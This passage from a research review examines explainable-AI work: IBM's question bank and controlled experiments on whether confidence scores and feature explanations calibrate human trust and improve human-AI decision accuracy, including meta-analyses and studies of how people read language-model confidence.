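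A question has to specify exactly what information its answer depends on before it can become a function. The "why not" function, for example, needs the case and the label the user expected. If the user hasn't named the label, the language model looks for it earlier in the conversation and asks the user if it isn't there. The IBM researchers recommended this kind of exchange in 2020.

In tests on single questions, the language model picked the right function 86% of the time. Between 91% and 94% of its answers were faithful to what the function had returned, and the rest added or distorted something. Nguyen and colleagues also had 30 people use an existing explanation chatbot, TalkToModel, with its original conversation software and with theirs. Participants answered 92.1% of questions about a diabetes model correctly with the new software and 59.0% with the old. Both versions used the same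 underlying explanations, so the experiment shows the value of better conversation software but doesn't test the choice of questions.

Agents, AI systems that plan and carry out a series of actions, are a harder case. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*, a research workshop abstract on IBM's website, lists what their users need to understand: the chain of actions an agent could set off, the risks, and why a response takes so long. The organizers write that these needs are hard to meet even with their expanded frameworks. The bank's nine categories all concern a model and its predictions. "What if" could be stretched to cover an action an agent is considering, but no category covers what the agent has already done or whether it can be undone.

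### Citations and the missing comparison

By May 2023, Google Scholar listed 434 citations of the original paper. Sipos and colleagues found that many papers mentioned the bank only in a literature review or a theoretical argument, and that few used it to investigate what users needed. The exceptions included the Merlin study and a medical prototype whose designers had adapted the bank into a library of user needs.

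Some projects have borrowed only a little from the question bank. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025), a form for recording what kinds of explanation a system can give, takes its "what if", "how to be that" and "how to still be this" types from the bank. *XAIR*, a framework for explanations in augmented reality by Xu, Yu and colleagues at Meta, cites the bank as one source for one of its seven types of content.

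None of these projects compared products designed with and without the bank. In 2023 Sipos and colleagues suggested evaluating how useful the bank is in developing an actual AI system. Xu and colleagues evaluated their own framework in a similar way. Ten designers used it to plan explanations for two everyday situations, and 12 users then tried a working system that followed the designers' proposals. A similar study of the bank would also need a group of designers working without it to measure its effect.

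## Controlled experiments on confidence scores and explanations

The question bank still lacks a controlled comparison, but Zhang and colleagues ran one for two of the answers a product might give. They showed some people a model's confidence scores, others an explanation of each prediction, and the rest neither. They measured when people relied on the model and how often their final decisions were right.

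### The confidence experiment

The 72 participants, all workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, predicted whether people in the 1994 census data earned more than $50,000. They were unlikely to know much about the subject, so the researchers showed them, next to each of the eight attributes, how many people in ten with that attribute had the higher income. For the 50-year-old manager, the number was five for his occupation and two for his years of education. Participants also practiced on 20 cases, learning the right answer and the model's prediction after each one.

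Participants then judged 40 new cases. In each case, they made a prediction, saw some information about the model, and chose between their own answer and the model's. Afterwards they learned whether each answer was right. They received $3, plus five cents for every correct final answer, and lost two cents for every wrong one.

The researchers varied three things, which produced eight conditions with nine people in each:

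- Half the participants saw the model's confidence score, worded as the number of times out of ten that it was right about similar people.
- Half saw the model's prediction before choosing. The others had to decide whether to hand over the decision without seeing it.
- Half worked with a model that lacked marital status, the most important attribute. These participants knew that they had information the model didn't.

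Each participant had 40 cases, eight from each of five confidence bands, from 50–60% to 90–100%. A random sample would have contained fewer uncertain cases. The even spread lowered the model's accuracy from about 84% to 75%, the score expected of a calibrated model because the midpoints of the five bands average 75%. Participants scored 65% on their own.

Trust was measured mainly by the switch percentage, which is how often a participant took the model's answer over their own when the two differed, or handed over the decision when the model's answer was hidden. Participants who didn't see confidence scores switched at roughly the same rate whether the model was confident or not. Those who saw scores switched significantly more often when confidence was above 80%. Between 50% and 80% the two groups behaved similarly, although participants who saw scores seemed slightly more reluctant to switch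 when confidence was below 60%.

The effect of showing a confidence score depended on how high the score was. This interaction was strong (F(4,256) = 15.8, p < 0.001), and the researchers found no sign that it differed when the model's prediction was hidden (p = 0.90). People were thus willing to delegate a decision to the model after seeing only its score.

This is good evidence that confidence scores can calibrate trust. These users adjusted their behavior sensibly, although IBM's designers had doubted that users could do much with such scores. However, the conditions were favorable, with accurate scores, simple wording, and feedback after every case.

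Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in joint accuracy between people who saw confidence scores and people who didn't. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) give the joint accuracy in that experiment as 73%, higher than the participants' accuracy alone but slightly lower than the model's.

### Why accuracy did not improve

An example with invented numbers shows how trust can improve without making decisions more accurate. Suppose the AI is confident in half of the cases and uncertain in the other half, and the overall accuracies match those in the experiment.

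| Cases | AI alone | Person alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI confident | 95% | 78% |
| AI uncertain | 55% | 52% |
| All | 75% | 65% |

A person with well-calibrated trust might accept the AI's answer whenever it is confident and use their own judgment otherwise. Their accuracy would be (95 + 52) / 2 = 73.5%. That is much better than working alone, but they would score 75% by accepting every answer, because even though the AI does badly on the uncertain cases, the person does slightly worse.

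If the person scored 70% on the uncertain half, the same rule would give (95 + 70) / 2 = 82.5%. The pair would achieve complementary performance, doing better together than either does alone. Ignoring the AI when its confidence is low helps only if the person is more likely to be right in those cases.

Zhang and colleagues similarly explain their result by suggesting that the error boundaries of people and the model were largely aligned, so both tended to fail on the same cases. Participants were less accurate than the model in all five confidence bands, though the gap was smaller when the model was uncertain. This is unsurprising, because participants got their expertise from numbers drawn from the model's own training data.

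Marital status could have given some participants an advantage over the model, but knowing that they had this extra information made no significant difference to their trust. The information may have helped little, since removing it lowered the model's accuracy by only about one percentage point. The other attributes probably carried most of the same information.

The extra reliance on confident predictions should still have helped a little. In the example, suppose seeing scores makes the person accept the AI's answer in an additional fifth of the confident cases where they disagree, regardless of who is right. Accuracy on those cases rises by a fifth of the 17-point gap, or 3.4 points, which is 1.7 points overall. An experiment with 36 people in each group could easily miss a gain of that size, so the result is evidence against a large improvement in accuracy but doesn't rule out a small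 one.

### The explanation experiment

In the second experiment, the researchers replaced the confidence scores with Shapley feature attributions. Orange bars showed contributions toward a high income and blue bars showed contributions toward a low one. All participants saw the prediction, and the model used all eight attributes.

Explanations had no detectable effect on trust calibration. Participants who saw them switched at about the same rate at every confidence level, much like those who saw only the prediction (p = 0.66 for the difference between the groups' overall rates). Joint accuracy was lower with explanations, but not significantly.

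But the experiment added only nine people. Zhang and colleagues compared them with 18 from the first experiment, nine who had seen the prediction alone and nine who had also seen a confidence score. They recruited the new nine separately instead of randomly assigning people to all three groups. The groups were also small. By a standard calculation, a simple comparison between two groups of nine has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.4 standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect.

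The experiment therefore can't rule out a useful effect of explanations. The paper's limitations section mentions the participants' lack of expertise, the artificial task and the need for accurate confidence scores, but not the size of this sample. The data better support the narrower conclusion that these explanations changed people's reliance less than confidence scores did (p < 0.001).

The researchers' account of why the explanations might have failed is plausible whatever the true size of the effect. As in the manager example, the longest bars can look convincing even when the total is close to zero, and people without training in machine learning may not have thought to add up the bars. In both of the paper's low-confidence examples, marriage was the main reason for predicting a higher income, and it is a sensible reason whether or not the model is confident.

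Participants may also have ignored the bars or found them overwhelming. The researchers acknowledge that the chart's design or the Shapley method could be at fault, and that other types of explanation might work better. They cite their earlier fairness experiment, in which explanations of what would reverse a prediction seemed to alarm people more.

### The contrast with Lai and Tan

In an earlier experiment, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people to identify deceptive hotel reviews. Participants who saw explanations accepted more of the AI's answers and made more accurate decisions, which appeared to show that explanations help.

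However, the AI was right 87% of the time, while people working alone were right 51% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Any increase in trust would therefore have improved their results. Zhang and colleagues found that acceptance had risen for both correct and incorrect predictions, so trust had increased without becoming better calibrated.

When a person and an AI disagree on a task with two possible answers, one of them must be right. By a rough calculation that assumes their errors are independent, the AI would be right in about 87% of disagreements in the hotel-review task but only about 62% in the income task. Accepting the AI's answer without thinking is therefore a good strategy in the hotel-review task, where the gap in ability is larger, and a mediocre one in the income task.

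Even in the hotel-review task, people with the AI's help did worse than the AI alone. Bansal and colleagues list the joint accuracy of people and AI as 74.6%. They found the same pattern in every study in their survey of experiments on automatically generated explanations. People did better with the AI than without it, but the AI alone would have done better still.

### Larger experiments on explanations

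Bansal and colleagues designed experiments to make complementary performance more likely. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. For the review tasks, they offered a bonus that nobody could earn by copying the AI. Each condition had about 100 participants.

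People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score outperformed both the AI and people working alone on all three tasks. On the beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people alone. The experiments had no group that saw recommendations without scores, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the scores.

Adding explanations to the scores brought no significant improvement on any task. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Explanations written by a person did not solve the problem. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones, and a good argument can persuade people to accept a wrong answer.

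The researchers also tested an "adaptive" explanation, which gave reasons for the AI's answer when the AI was confident and added reasons for its second choice when it wasn't. As intended, this made people less likely to agree with uncertain recommendations, but it did not significantly raise their accuracy. As in the IBM experiment, doubting the AI helped only if the person could then find the right answer.

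Differences between the tasks also support the IBM researchers' point about error boundaries. The beer reviews and logic questions included many items that people found hard but the AI got right, and some that people found easy but the AI got wrong. The book reviews had fewer such cases, and the gain over people alone was only 2.2%, compared with 20.1% for the logic questions.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) is a closer match for IBM's explanation experiment. It used the same census data and added a second task, predicting whether defendants would re-offend. It had 300 participants, 50 in each condition. The explanations were short rules listing attributes that were enough to determine the AI's prediction, and no participants saw confidence scores.

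On the census task, people were more accurate with the AI's prediction than without it, but adding the explanation made no significant difference (p = 0.28). People followed correct predictions more often than incorrect ones, but explanations did not significantly improve their ability to tell the two apart. This isn't an exact replication, because the explanations took a different form from IBM's. Still, it suggests that explaining this kind of prediction does little to help users catch errors, and the evidence is much stronger than nine people could provide.

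### Meta-analyses

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to these results.

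The relative ability of people and the AI mattered far more. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one experiment in the analysis, which used the same design for several tasks, people scored 81% at classifying birds, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

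The analysis compared separate experiments, and those with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways. It also measured performance, not trust calibration, so it does not contradict IBM's finding that confidence scores improve calibration. It does make it less likely that IBM's failure to improve accuracy was specific to the census task.

The same researchers have since built an automated version that covers only generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers. Across the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the human-AI combination performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

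This time, people improved more over working alone when the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002). The researchers treat the finding as exploratory because they tested many factors without correcting for multiple comparisons. As in Lai and Tan's study, people may have improved only because the explanations persuaded them to accept more answers from an AI that performed better than they did.

### When confidence scores are wrong

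IBM's participants saw accurate confidence scores, but many real systems are overconfident. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and advice from a simulated AI that labeled its confidence high, medium or low. Participants answered each puzzle before and after seeing the advice. Their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label showed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one, but by only 2 points when the label was misleading.

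The 20-point gain overstates what a real calibrated model could achieve. Fregosi and colleagues counted every confident error as miscalibrated, but a calibrated model that reports 80% confidence is still wrong one time in five. Their results are better evidence that confident errors can do harm, because people accepted wrong advice more readily when the AI expressed high confidence in it.

Users can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score if they get feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people used only an AI's confidence score to judge whether it was right, and learned the answer after each of 50 trials. With an overconfident AI, they improved from 55% correct in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. People with an underconfident AI did about as well by the end. When the researchers reversed the scores, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably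 wrong, 44% of participants failed to adapt.

The scores in that experiment separated right answers from wrong ones unusually well, and feedback was immediate. A doctor using a risk model may wait months to learn whether a prediction was right, and a manager who rejects a job applicant may never find out.

*As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which Liao co-authored, found that users' confidence in their own judgment moved toward the AI's stated confidence. This complicates the rule of trusting whichever side is more confident, because the user's confidence is no longer independent of the AI's.

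### Confidence expressed in words

Language models usually answer people in prose, without a confidence score. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible responses.

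On multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right one only about 60% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right.

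In another version, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". The researchers assigned these phrases without regard to the model's confidence, then selected the responses in which the phrase happened to match it. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The models are now old, but the experiment suggests that such phrases can convey some of the same information as a confidence score.

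As in the IBM experiment, better-calibrated trust did not produce better decisions. The answers participants chose for themselves on the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to improve on the model. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39%.
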